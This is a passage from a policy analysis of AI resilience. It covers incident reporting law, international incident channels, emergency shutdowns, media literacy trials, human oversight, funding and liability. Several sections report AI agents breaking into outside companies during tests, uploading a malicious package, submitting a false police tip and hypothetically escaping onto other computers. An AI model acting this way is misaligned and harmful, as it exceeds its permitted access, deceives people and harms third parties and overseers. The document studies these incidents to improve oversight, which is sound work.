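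Under this definition, a developer must decide whether a model was deceptive before knowing whether to report the incident, but investigators often can't tell until they have studied the incident in detail. A simpler trigger, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, would have covered the Hugging Face attack without a debate about deception.

Anthropic's cases had a more ordinary cause. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. British government testers reported another incident, which suggests that outside evaluators can find cases a developer might miss. CNN (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026)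 and The Indian Express (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026) reported on the other break-ins.

The false tip did much less damage but reveals a different weakness. In July, a Claude model submitted invented information to a police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. The police had the message from the start but did not know that an AI had written it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the submission, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

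None of the legal deadlines would have shortened this delay, because each begins only when the developer learns of the incident. The tip also seems too minor to meet any of the three definitions in the table of rules. For the incident to be detected promptly, Anthropic would have had to check what its agents were doing on real websites, or the agents would have had to identify themselves so that the police knew whom to call. After finding this and other unintended actions, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Reporting should produce this kind of learning, although so far only one company is known to have made this change.

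In all these cases, the public learned what had happened from a victim, the press or the developers, rather than from a mandatory report. Voluntary disclosure worked better than one might have expected, but Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

The incidents have increased support for broader rules, even among developers. OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In November, a state report written with expert advice recommended wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are recommendations, so the narrow definition still applies.

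### Objections to reporting

Companies worry that their incident reports will be used as evidence against them. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose safety tests could discourage developers from testing thoroughly, since they would not have to report problems they had not found. Fear of liability affects reporting in medicine, where 72% of physicians in a survey cited by Wei and Heim said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

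A safe harbour rule would protect companies from liability arising from their reports. A narrow version seems best. Hugging Face, for example, could still sue over a break-in but could not use the developer's report as evidence. This would encourage companies to report candidly while still leaving them liable for what they did. The European Commission already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. To stop companies from avoiding tests, Arnold and Llerena recommend that the law set minimum requirements for risk assessment.

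Trade secrets are a harder problem. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a report to other developers could describe a dangerous event without revealing the model's architecture, training methods or data. This would be enough to warn them, but often not enough to investigate the event. To learn from the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena want to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents received and whether earlier incidents should have alerted OpenAI. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Confidential reports to government could contain the rest, if the agency can require developers to answer its questions and can protect the answers.

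Reports can also expose weaknesses to attackers. People who find software flaws delay publication until there is a fix, but this is less effective for AI models because developers cannot always eliminate dangerous behaviour and may only make it less likely. The authorities could therefore publish the type of failure and the precautions that would have helped, and share the exact method only with people who need it. This protects the public less well than full disclosure, because outside experts often notice what officials overlook.

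The last worry is that companies will simply not report. Penalties help, as do audits and separate channels for employees and users. Independent sources also make it possible to estimate how much is missing, using a method that ecologists apply to animal populations. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, outside researchers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

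The developers' list includes 12 of the 30 incidents that the researchers found, so it contains an estimated 40% of all incidents. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If both mostly contain incidents that made the news, they will overlap more than independent lists would, and the true total will be higher than estimated. The method also cannot reveal kinds of incidents that neither group can detect.

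Without such an estimate, the number of reports is easy to misread. The number may rise because AI has become more dangerous or because people have become better at reporting, and a company with many reports may be safer than one with none.

More reporting rules do not necessarily bring better information. Twenty-two US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which duplicate each other. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a federated system for AI incidents, in which different organisations collect reports under a shared framework. It also suggests an investigative safety board to find the root causes of significant incidents. The board would address a gap that reporting rules leave, because reports are of little use unless someone has the time and expertise to study them.

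### Sharing between governments

An AI incident can start in one country and cause damage in another, so one country's reports are useful to others. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries that have signed suitable agreements. American authorities could therefore learn from European reports about American companies. Sharing in the other direction may be harder because some US state laws restrict what officials can share from assessments of AI models that companies use internally.

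The EU is also seeking cooperation through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, warned that incidents like the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to happen again.

The most politically significant channel is between the United States and China. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the US had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. When the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

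The 2026 break-ins show why such a channel could matter. If an American company's agent escaped during a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government and consider retaliating. A quick message explaining the accident, naming the company and offering technical help could prevent a much larger conflict.

That message depends on the American government knowing what happened. Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible, and the false police tip took two months to surface. A narrow domestic reporting law could therefore leave an international channel with nothing to transmit. The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with this by generally requiring countries to set up national reporting systems before they join its own. The US has state laws for AI but no equivalent federal duty.

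The other difficulty is trust, because a government that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway agent. The other side would want evidence before accepting that explanation. Technical records from the company would help, but they may contain information that the company and its government want to keep secret. The channel would still be useful for less suspicious cases, and using it regularly for those could make an urgent message more credible.

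### Plans for an AI emergency

A reporting system also has to identify the few incidents that need an immediate response. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* draws on research that distinguishes incidents from emergencies and crises, and on other industries' methods for adding up small events and acting before harm occurs. One agent that reaches an outside website may require only a report. If similar agents enter the systems of twenty hospitals in a day, officials should treat it as an emergency even if no patient has died.

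Agreeing on such thresholds beforehand saves time and makes it harder to ignore a warning for political or commercial reasons. A plan also has to name the people who can declare an emergency, the companies and agencies they will contact, and the steps each will take. The 2025 US AI Action Plan recommended building capacity for AI incident response. Wei and Heim read this as mostly about security incidents, in which someone attacks an AI system, rather than accidents that an AI system causes.

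California's November recommendations would go further by requiring companies to have independently checked procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and by letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Such an order could stop a closed model that runs on its developer's servers, but not copies of an open-weight model or an agent that had already copied itself to someone else's computers.

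A shutdown would also affect everyone who relies on the model for ordinary work. If a hospital used it to schedule operations and check prescriptions, a shutdown meant to prevent harm could hurt patients. Officials would know this and might hesitate when speed mattered most. They could act with more confidence if hospitals had already practised working without the model for a few days.

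## Strengthening institutions and public understanding

Some resilience measures depend on people noticing an unfamiliar problem and deciding what to do about it. An official may have to judge whether a new kind of AI failure is serious, and a nurse may have to notice that an AI system has recommended the wrong dose. Other measures, such as screening DNA orders and restoring a hospital's files, respond to threats that people already understand.

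### What institutional capacity requires

The report's executive summary lists "institutional capacity to respond to novel threats" among the main resilience measures, but section 3.5 does not define the phrase. Bengio and colleagues come closest to a definition when they explain why governments struggle with AI. Some institutions lack technical expertise, companies keep much of the relevant information private, and a major law typically takes years to pass while the best AI systems improve from month to month. An agency with enough capacity would therefore need experts, access to companies' information, and legal powers it could use quickly.

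Rules based on computing power show why regulators need expertise and speed. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. But developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a small Qwen model that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini in this way. Users can also add tools and private data that the developer never tested. An agency that only enforced the original threshold would miss these changes. It needs staff who notice that the rule no longer works and the authority to update it.

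Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if regulators looked beyond model developers. However, the paper calls for other kinds of oversight to complement rules for models, not replace them.

Good information is also of little use without a procedure for acting on it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes an evaluation of an AI system that helped a tax department find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it identified did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for handling the warnings.

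The report cites a study of health systems during COVID-19 as its evidence that strong institutions help societies adapt. The comparison is reasonable, since hospitals had to respond to a new disease. But most countries already had public health agencies in 2020, and few have an equivalent for AI.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain is an exception. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) set up a Societal Resilience Team to monitor how people use advanced AI and to advise the government on the risks. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, from 2025, gives the team's four priorities:

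- overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as managing energy grids
- emotional dependence on AI companions
- fraud and other crime
- financial instability caused by AI agents that react to each other.

The team chose risks that current or near-term systems could cause and that it could track and reduce. This is a practical start, but it favours harms that are easy to measure.

In March 2026 AISI published a study of what tasks AI agents perform, based on an analysis of 177,000 agent tools. AISI has also developed a way to measure how much AI models help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime, and worked with the government's Future of Work Unit on a pilot study of productivity. This research can help officials decide which risks to prepare for. The three projects examine what AI does and don't test whether any resilience measure works, though the team plans to test possible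 solutions.

AISI had a more direct test of its capacity in 2026, when it discovered that AI agents in one of its own routine cybersecurity tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Within months, it disclosed the incident, changed the security of its tests and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted an attack. The incident shows that experts can make serious mistakes with AI, but also that AISI could find its own mistake and respond to it.

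AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. However, its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. The European Commission, by contrast, has strong legal powers but few staff to use them.

### Trials of media literacy

Media literacy programmes teach people to judge whether information is reliable. The report lists them as a way to resist deception by AI-generated content, and two of the sources it cites tested such programmes.

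*Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (Ali and Qazi, 2021) describes a randomised experiment with 750 people in low- and middle-income areas of Lahore, Pakistan. A third of them received no training. Another third watched a three-minute video on spotting false news, with advice to check the source, look for altered images or incorrect language, and be wary of content that tries to provoke strong emotions. The rest watched the video, and then an interviewer told them how they had judged three false stories and pointed out the clues in each. The researchers assigned small areas of the city, rather than individuals, to the three groups so that neighbours would not pass on the lessons.

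The video alone had no significant effect. With feedback, people improved at identifying false news by 0.14 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. For true and false news together, the improvement was 0.076 standard deviations, or about three percentile points.

This result is discouraging for the cheapest programmes. The video's advice resembles tips that Facebook showed its users in 14 countries in 2017, and Facebook's research arm helped fund the study. Feedback worked better, but interviewers had to deliver it in person, which would be expensive to do across a whole country.

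Media literacy training can also make people distrust true information. In Lahore, women who received feedback became more likely to call both false and true stories false, so they were no better at telling them apart. Most of the benefit went to men and people with stronger digital skills. Across all participants, the effect on recognising true news was negative but not statistically significant.

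Training people to spot false stories can also make them distrust true ones. Even a small increase in distrust can outweigh the benefit, because true stories may be much more common than false ones. Suppose someone sees 90 true stories and 10 false ones. If training helps them catch one more false story but makes them reject another 5% of the true ones, they avoid one mistake but make four or five new ones.

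Ali and Qazi tested people one week after the training and again after four to six weeks. Fifteen months later, they asked about false COVID-19 claims. Most participants already recognised these claims, and training made no overall difference. But on stories they had not heard, trained participants were 0.09 standard deviations more accurate. They also reported more social distancing. This suggests that some of the benefit lasts, although the evidence comes from a subgroup and from self-reported behaviour.

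Other results from India are also mixed. Ali and Qazi cite a study in which online tips helped educated social media users, but the effect faded. The tips had no effect when interviewers read them aloud to rural people with little experience of social media. In another study, in-person training on fact-checking websites and image searches had no significant effect.

Courses designed for a particular community may work better. In *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Communities of Color*, Lee, Moore and Hancock (2024) evaluated courses that the nonprofit PEN America and local partners designed for Black, Latino, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and Native American communities. They ran a field study with people recruited through community outreach and a randomised trial with Latinos recruited through a survey company, with 370 participants in total. Participants in both studies learned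 media literacy skills, but only those recruited through community outreach became better at distinguishing true news from false.

The randomised trial has the stronger design, and its participants learned the lessons but did not get better at applying them. The field study found a better result, perhaps because people pay more attention to a course when they hear about it from an organisation they trust. But it did not assign people to the course at random, so other differences could explain the result.

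The experiment in Lahore used false stories from before today's AI image generators and chatbots, so it does not show how well training works against AI-generated content. Some of the advice is now less useful. Incorrect language and badly altered images are less reliable clues because AI can write fluent text and create photorealistic images. Checking the source should still help, because even a realistic video deserves suspicion if it comes from an unknown account. Watermarks can identify some AI-generated content, but people can remove them.

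Conversations with chatbots require different skills, since there may be no article or account to check. A person could ask whether they are talking to an AI, but this helps only if the system answers truthfully. In June 2026, AISI released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It covers text and speech in five languages.

### Keeping people in the loop

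The report lists human-in-the-loop design, in which a person approves or supervises an AI system's actions, as a way to absorb shocks, because people can keep critical functions going when AI fails. The source for this entry is a 2015 survey of systems engineering, so it offers a general principle rather than evidence about today's AI.

A pharmacist who supervises an AI system has to catch its mistakes while it is working and take over when it stops. Catching mistakes is difficult because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and discount evidence that it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

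A reliable AI system can make its human reviewer less alert, which weakens the case for treating the reviewer as an independent layer of defence. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 200 out of 10,000 prescriptions. A pharmacist who checks every prescription independently and catches 90% of the mistakes lets 20 through. If the pharmacist has come to trust the system and catches only half, 100 get through.

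Taking over from AI requires skills that people may lose when they stop using them. In a study cited in the International AI Safety Report, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after they began using it. This is an early result, and the report calls for more research. There may also be too few staff to take over. If a clinic uses AI to read 500 scans a day but its doctors can read only 100 without it, the clinic needs a plan for choosing which patients come first.

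Organisations can make rejecting an AI suggestion as easy as accepting it, since extra effort discouraged corrections in the experiment. Making reviewers more accountable for their decisions may also help. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. A hospital could add a few known errors to its AI system's suggestions in a safe exercise and see whether staff notice them, or switch the system off for a shift.

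These drills take time, and people use AI partly to save time. The drills are most worthwhile where a failure could injure someone or interrupt an essential service. Human approval also becomes less useful when an AI agent takes hundreds of actions an hour, because the person approving them has little time to think about each one. It makes more sense to require approval for actions that are hard to undo.

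### Preparing for changes in the labour market

The report uses job losses as an example of how the four functions of resilience apply to a gradual social problem.

| Function | Measures in the report | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Monitoring skills to identify jobs at risk; expanding digital infrastructure | Data on AI use in particular occupations are scarce |
| Absorb | Public-private training partnerships; unemployment insurance | Insurance often excludes people who have never had a job |
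| Recover | Reskilling and redevelopment programmes | Studies of retraining have mixed results |
| Adapt | Lifelong learning | It is hard to predict which skills employers will need |

The difficulty with unemployment insurance matters because early evidence suggests AI most affects people at the start of their careers. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment. But other American research found that employment in AI-exposed jobs had fallen for younger workers while holding steady or rising for older ones. A British study found that firms with high exposure had slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. A graduate who cannot find a first job may need help gaining experience rather than compensation for lost wages.

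Identifying jobs at risk is harder than counting the tasks that AI can do. According to research in the report, automating the expert parts of a job tends to lower the skills it requires, so more people can do it but wages fall. Automating the simpler parts tends to raise wages and the required skills but reduce the number of jobs. Workers in two occupations that are equally exposed to AI could therefore need different help.

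The report's example repeatedly includes retraining, even though the earlier chapter on labour markets describes the evidence for it as mixed. Governments could test retraining programmes on a small scale before relying on them, and compare participants' later jobs and wages with those of similar workers who did not take part. Income support is a safer choice while the evidence remains weak, because it does not depend on predicting which skills will be valuable.

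### AI in public administration

Bengio and colleagues also suggest that AI could strengthen government, for example by taking on work when officials are overwhelmed. After a sudden wave of layoffs, an AI system might process benefit claims that would otherwise take staff months. AI could also make it cheaper to check that companies follow the rules, and help citizens comment on policies.

The report's main source for these claims is a paper by Bullock and colleagues, who argue mostly from theory about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as systems that perform at least as well as the top 10% of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They note that the US government had recorded over 1,000 uses of AI, but most helped officials organise data or make decisions rather than acting independently. The paper gives good reasons to think that AI could improve government,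 but it does not test whether AI makes a country more resilient.

One of the better examples concerns tax audits. The American tax authority used simple software to start audits of people who claimed a credit for low-income workers, partly because their returns were easy to check automatically. This contributed to a high audit rate that disproportionately affected Black single mothers. More capable AI could consider individual circumstances and examine the complicated returns of rich people. That would be an improvement, but officials would still have to choose to use AI this way.

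Bullock and colleagues also identify problems with accountability. Nobody can punish an AI system as they would an official, and a model that many agencies use could repeat the same mistake in all of them. An emergency could make this worse, if a fault in a widely used model disrupted businesses and disabled the agencies meant to help them. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, former AISI employee Peter Wallich similarly argues that as governments build AI into more of their processes, small gaps can accumulate until officials gradually lose visibility and control.

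Surveillance is a more serious danger, because the information that helps a government respond to a crisis can also help it control people. Bullock and colleagues use "legibility" to mean how well a state can see what happens in society. Governments need some legibility to collect taxes or track a disease, but the cost of labour has limited how much they can watch. Watching the 240,000 hours of video that 10,000 cameras produce each day would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. AI could remove most of this limit.

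Cheap monitoring could also lead to what the paper calls "perfect enforcement", in which authorities punish even trivial offences. Many laws assume that officials will use discretion. In 2022, for example, American regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Automatic enforcement might encourage lawmakers to fix outdated rules, but until they did, people could face unintended penalties.

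AI could also concentrate power by reducing the number of people a government needs. Thousands of officials can refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it. If a few leaders could give the same work to AI systems that obeyed them, this protection would disappear. Bullock and colleagues also consider the opposite risk, that citizens and criminals use AI to hide their activities so well that the state can no longer enforce its laws. They argue that a free society needs a state that is neither too powerful nor too weak.

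The report mentions surveillance in its discussion of whether AI favours attackers or defenders. That comparison is less helpful for surveillance, because a government can defend against one threat while endangering its own citizens. Giving the government better tools before anyone else, as companies do for defenders in cybersecurity, would not solve this problem. Courts, journalists and legislators need enough access to check how the government uses these tools.

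Governments can also choose tools that reveal less about individuals. A health agency can detect an outbreak by testing a district's wastewater instead of tracking people's phones. For cases where an agency needs personal records, Bullock and colleagues point to techniques that share particular facts without revealing all the data. An official could then confirm that someone qualifies for a benefit without seeing the rest of their file.

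## Who pays for resilience

Wastewater testing, reliance drills and the maintenance of open-source software cost money, and whoever pays for them usually receives only a small part of the benefit. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect individual organisations to underinvest in resilience. AI developers also have limited incentive to invest in it, because they bear only some of the cost of the harm their models could cause.

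### Why everyone invests too little

Suppose a service that warns hospitals about new AI-assisted attacks would cost $10 million a year and prevent $40 million in losses. A hundred hospitals would save $300,000 each, or $30 million in total. Their patients would save $6 million. The developer of the model the attackers use would save the remaining $4 million by avoiding lawsuits and lost customers.

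The service is worth four times its cost, but nobody gains enough to buy it alone. If the hospitals paid $100,000 each, each would come out $200,000 ahead. But a hospital would do even better if the other 99 paid and it received the warnings anyway. If enough hospitals wait for the others to pay, the service never starts.

The developer would pay for the whole service if it bore a large enough share of the losses. Let *s* be that share, *B* the losses the service prevents and *C* its cost. Paying is worthwhile for the developer when

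*s* × *B* > *C*

Here the developer bears 10% of the losses but would need to bear more than 25%. A government can therefore raise the developer's share, lower the service's cost, or pay for the service itself.

The problem is less severe for measures that mainly protect whoever pays for them. A hospital that buys offline backups keeps most of the benefit. But a company that pays to repair an open-source library also protects its competitors, which helps explain why volunteers still maintain software that much of the economy relies on.

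### Rewards for building resilience

The report lists several "positive" incentives, which make resilience cheaper or more profitable. One is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it. Such a commitment suits goods that few people want until an emergency, such as a drug against a rare pathogen, because it gives companies a customer before the emergency.

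The best-known example is a program for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying them for low-income countries. Manufacturers received a subsidy on their early doses and in return agreed to keep supplying the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that companies had developed three vaccines, which had been given to more than 150 million children and had saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

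Some of those lives would have been saved anyway, since donors could have bought vaccines in the ordinary way. Two of the three were also close to approval when the programme began, so the money did more to expand production than to encourage invention. Kremer had helped develop the idea of such commitments, so he was not a neutral judge. For resilience, the method would work best for things a buyer can specify and count, such as masks or doses of a drug, and less well for "secure software", which is harder to define in a contract.

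Tax credits lower the cost of a measure. If backups cost a hospital $100,000 a year and save it $80,000, it won't buy them, even if they save its patients another $50,000. A 30% credit reduces the cost to $70,000, so buying them saves the hospital money. However, public and charitable hospitals often pay no tax, so an ordinary credit is worth nothing to them. Part of the money also goes to companies that would have bought backups anyway.

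Public procurement uses the government's power as a customer. If a health ministry buys only scanners whose makers promise 15 years of security updates, manufacturers have a reason to offer the same updates to private hospitals. The ministry will probably pay more for each scanner, and small manufacturers may be unable to compete.

Prizes, such as those in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, pay only for success, so the sponsor doesn't have to guess which team will do best. They suit problems whose solutions judges can check. They are a poor way to fund the maintenance that follows, which can last for decades.

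The report also mentions reducing regulatory hurdles. This costs a government little, but some of the hurdles exist to protect people. A faster drug trial, for example, may miss a side effect.

### Liability and insurance

The report's "negative" incentives determine who bears the cost of harm. If courts made the developer in the example pay for 30% of the hospitals' and patients' losses, on top of its own losses, the developer would have enough reason to fund the warning service. If improving its safeguards prevented the same losses for less money, it might do that instead, and the hospitals would be just as well off.

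Liability works only if victims can show who caused the harm. A hospital may never learn which model its attackers used, or whether they would have succeeded without one. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the catastrophes that most worry people. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $100 million, or 5% of that.

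Insurance can help with smaller losses by putting a price on them. The hospital's $100,000 plan would halve the loss from a $10 million attack. If an insurer puts the chance of an attack at 5% a year, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. The plan could then reduce the premium by up to $250,000, and the manager only has to compare that saving with the plan's cost.

The insurer still has to estimate the chance of a loss, and it has few past AI incidents to go by. Better incident reports would help. A harder problem is that many losses may happen at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 hospitals can cope if ten of them suffer attacks each year, but it may go bankrupt if a flaw in one widely used model lets attackers into 500 of the hospitals in a week.

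### The report's funding figures

Section 3.5 names these commitments:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Research on techniques such as watermarking; public education about risks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Grants of up to £200,000 for projects that safeguard societal systems |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact |
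| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Several causes, including technical solutions to AI resilience |

The first four funders committed about $67 million in total, equal to about 0.2% of private investment in generative AI in 2024 alone ($33.9 billion). Including the OpenAI Foundation's pledge raises the percentage to 74%.

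It is unclear which of these figures the report relies on. The summary at the start of section 3.5 refers to commitments from industry-linked initiatives "in the tens of millions of dollars", but the text below cites the $25 billion pledge twice. The text also describes resilience investments as small relative to overall AI investment, which would be an odd way to describe 74%. The report evidently does not count the pledge as resilience funding, and it should have said so.

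Leaving the pledge out was reasonable because it also covers research on curing diseases and has no fixed deadline. If the Foundation spent half of it on resilience over ten years, that would be $1.25 billion a year, or 3.7% of the 2024 investment figure.

Even the lower ratio is only a rough guide, because it compares one year of investment with grants that may last several years. It also leaves out what governments and companies spend on cybersecurity, hospitals and public health under other names. That spending is far more than $67 million and funds many of the measures in the report's table.

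### Grants by December 2026

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds a large stake in OpenAI. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Later that year, its head of AI resilience, Wojciech Zaremba, announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5% of the $25 billion.

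Zaremba's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Some of the $130 million may therefore pay for research on model-level safeguards rather than measures outside the model. He promised to publish the grants soon. On 21 September, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to his essay as its latest news on resilience, although the Foundation had named some recipients of its health grants.

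By December the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments for all causes over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. A substantial part is for health. The Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April. In September it announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, according to Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026).

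The $50 million in the report appears to be the People-First AI Fund. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the fund gave $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations in December 2025 and later distributed the remaining $9.5 million. In October 2026, a second round gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits for community services, arts and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Recipients do not have to use AI. Local newspapers may well help people recognise false stories, but much of this funding is general charity. Without the first $50 million, the report's commitments come to about $17 million, or $1 for every $2,000 of investment.

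The largest new commitment is mostly in kind. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, training, technical support and partnerships for organisations that protect essential services, through a programme called *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the programme will start with American operators. Free model use worth $100,000 is valuable to a water company, but it may cost OpenAI much less than that to provide, and the water company still has to pay technicians to replace its old controllers. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* introduced another OpenAI programme, which offers vetted biodefence developers and US government partners access to a specialised biology model.

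Other funders have given less, or for broader purposes. The AI Safety Fund awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One project uses AI to detect biological threats, which is resilience in the report's sense, while another builds monitors for deceptive AI agents, which is closer to a model-level safeguard. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has up to £300 million from the government and companies, more than all the cash grants for resilience described here.

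Another weakness of funding from the OpenAI Foundation is that, unlike a government budget, it depends heavily on the value of OpenAI's shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, shows that nearly all the Foundation's wealth consisted of OpenAI shares and rights to more of them. If an OpenAI model caused a disaster, the shares could lose much of their value just as people needed the money to recover.

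### The objection that resilience shifts the burden

Some critics object to asking society to become resilient to AI at all. Simons and colleagues describe one version of this objection, that talk of resilience makes AI's course seem inevitable and shifts responsibility to the people who have to "adjust". They note that technology companies have used the word to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation, and cite the announcement of the $2 million Microsoft-OpenAI fund as an example.

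There is also an economic version. In the earlier example, attacks on hospitals cost the developer $4 million a year, so it would spend up to that amount on safeguards to prevent them. If taxpayers fund the warning service and the attacks stop, the developer saves $4 million a year without doing anything. It also has less reason to improve its safeguards, and those improvements might have protected people other than hospital patients.

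Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI, compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safe only as societies developed fire departments, wiring codes and testing laboratories. A critic could reply that a company is again asking everyone else to deal with the dangers of its product. The history of electricity supports the critic at least as much as Zaremba, because wiring codes and product tests placed demands on the people who made and installed the equipment.

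The objection is a good argument against making the public pay for everything, but not against resilience itself. Only the hospital can practise working without computers, but someone else can pay for the exercise. A 1% levy on the $33.9 billion invested in 2024 would have raised $339 million, about five times the $67 million that the smaller funders committed. Public officials could then decide how to spend it, whereas a company that donates can choose causes that suit its business.

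It makes sense to use both a levy and liability. A levy treats careful and careless developers alike, so it gives neither a reason to improve. Liability distinguishes between them, but it often pays out only after the harm and cannot cover the largest losses. The American nuclear industry has a related arrangement. Power plant operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that coverage. In exchange, the law limits their liability, so the public still bears the risk of the very worst accidents.

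### Measuring what companies contribute

Companies also affect resilience through how they design and sell their products. Simons and colleagues adapted the capacity framework, which Gandhi and colleagues had applied to Australia, to assess companies that deploy AI agents. They wrote 16 indicators, most of them based on practices given high priority in a risk management guide from the University of California, Berkeley.

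Four indicators concern vulnerability, including how widely a company deploys its agents and how much the agents are allowed to do without approval. Four concern coping, including whether users can stop an agent and repair the damage. The other eight concern adaptation, including outside testing, incident disclosure and tools that strengthen other organisations' defences.

The researchers tried the method on Microsoft, which publishes an unusual amount about its AI policies. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, read the passages that matched and assigned 142 of them to indicators.

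Microsoft's documents were most thorough on measures that also help it sell products, such as security tools, tests of what agents can do, and ways to give each agent an identity and limited permissions. The researchers found much less on measures that could cost the company money, such as emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed by an agent, and full disclosure of incidents. In the documents, "remediation" usually meant repairing a computer system. Microsoft promised further review and mitigations for models with the most dangerous capabilities, including the ability to automate AI research completely, but did not rule out deploying them.

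The documents also showed Microsoft, which had paid into a resilience fund, increasing society's exposure to failures. It encourages customers to move from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers", while its guidance leaves much of the responsibility for safe use with them. This is the burden-shifting that critics describe.

The number of passages was a poor measure of commitment. Risk thresholds had 25 passages, more than any other indicator, yet the researchers found no firm limit that would stop Microsoft from deploying a model. A company could score well on this count by writing at length about a problem without promising to do anything. The paper is also inconsistent about emergency measures. It says in its discussion that the documents did not cover rapid intervention, but its evidence for that indicator includes a Microsoft tool that detects and stops risky actions by agents.

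Simons and colleagues assessed what Microsoft discloses, not what it does, and they caution that one company cannot represent an industry. They have not yet checked whether other readers would classify the passages the same way, or whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer incidents. But the same pattern is plausible at other companies, which have similar commercial incentives. If it does hold more widely, regulators who want developers to contribute to resilience should concentrate on shutdown procedures, compensation and incident disclosure, since companies already have good reasons to sell security tools.

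## Open-weight models and the weight given to resilience

Regulators can demand shutdown procedures only from a company that still controls its model, and a company gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights. Protection against misuse then has to come from what the company did before the release or from measures outside the model. The case for resilience is therefore strongest for open-weight models, although the 2026 report does not fully make this argument.

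### What changes when the weights are public

Bengio and colleagues note that websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a dangerous open-weight model, which makes it harder for casual users to find, but people who already have a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. Similarly, companies that build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and its developer cannot make them install a repaired version.

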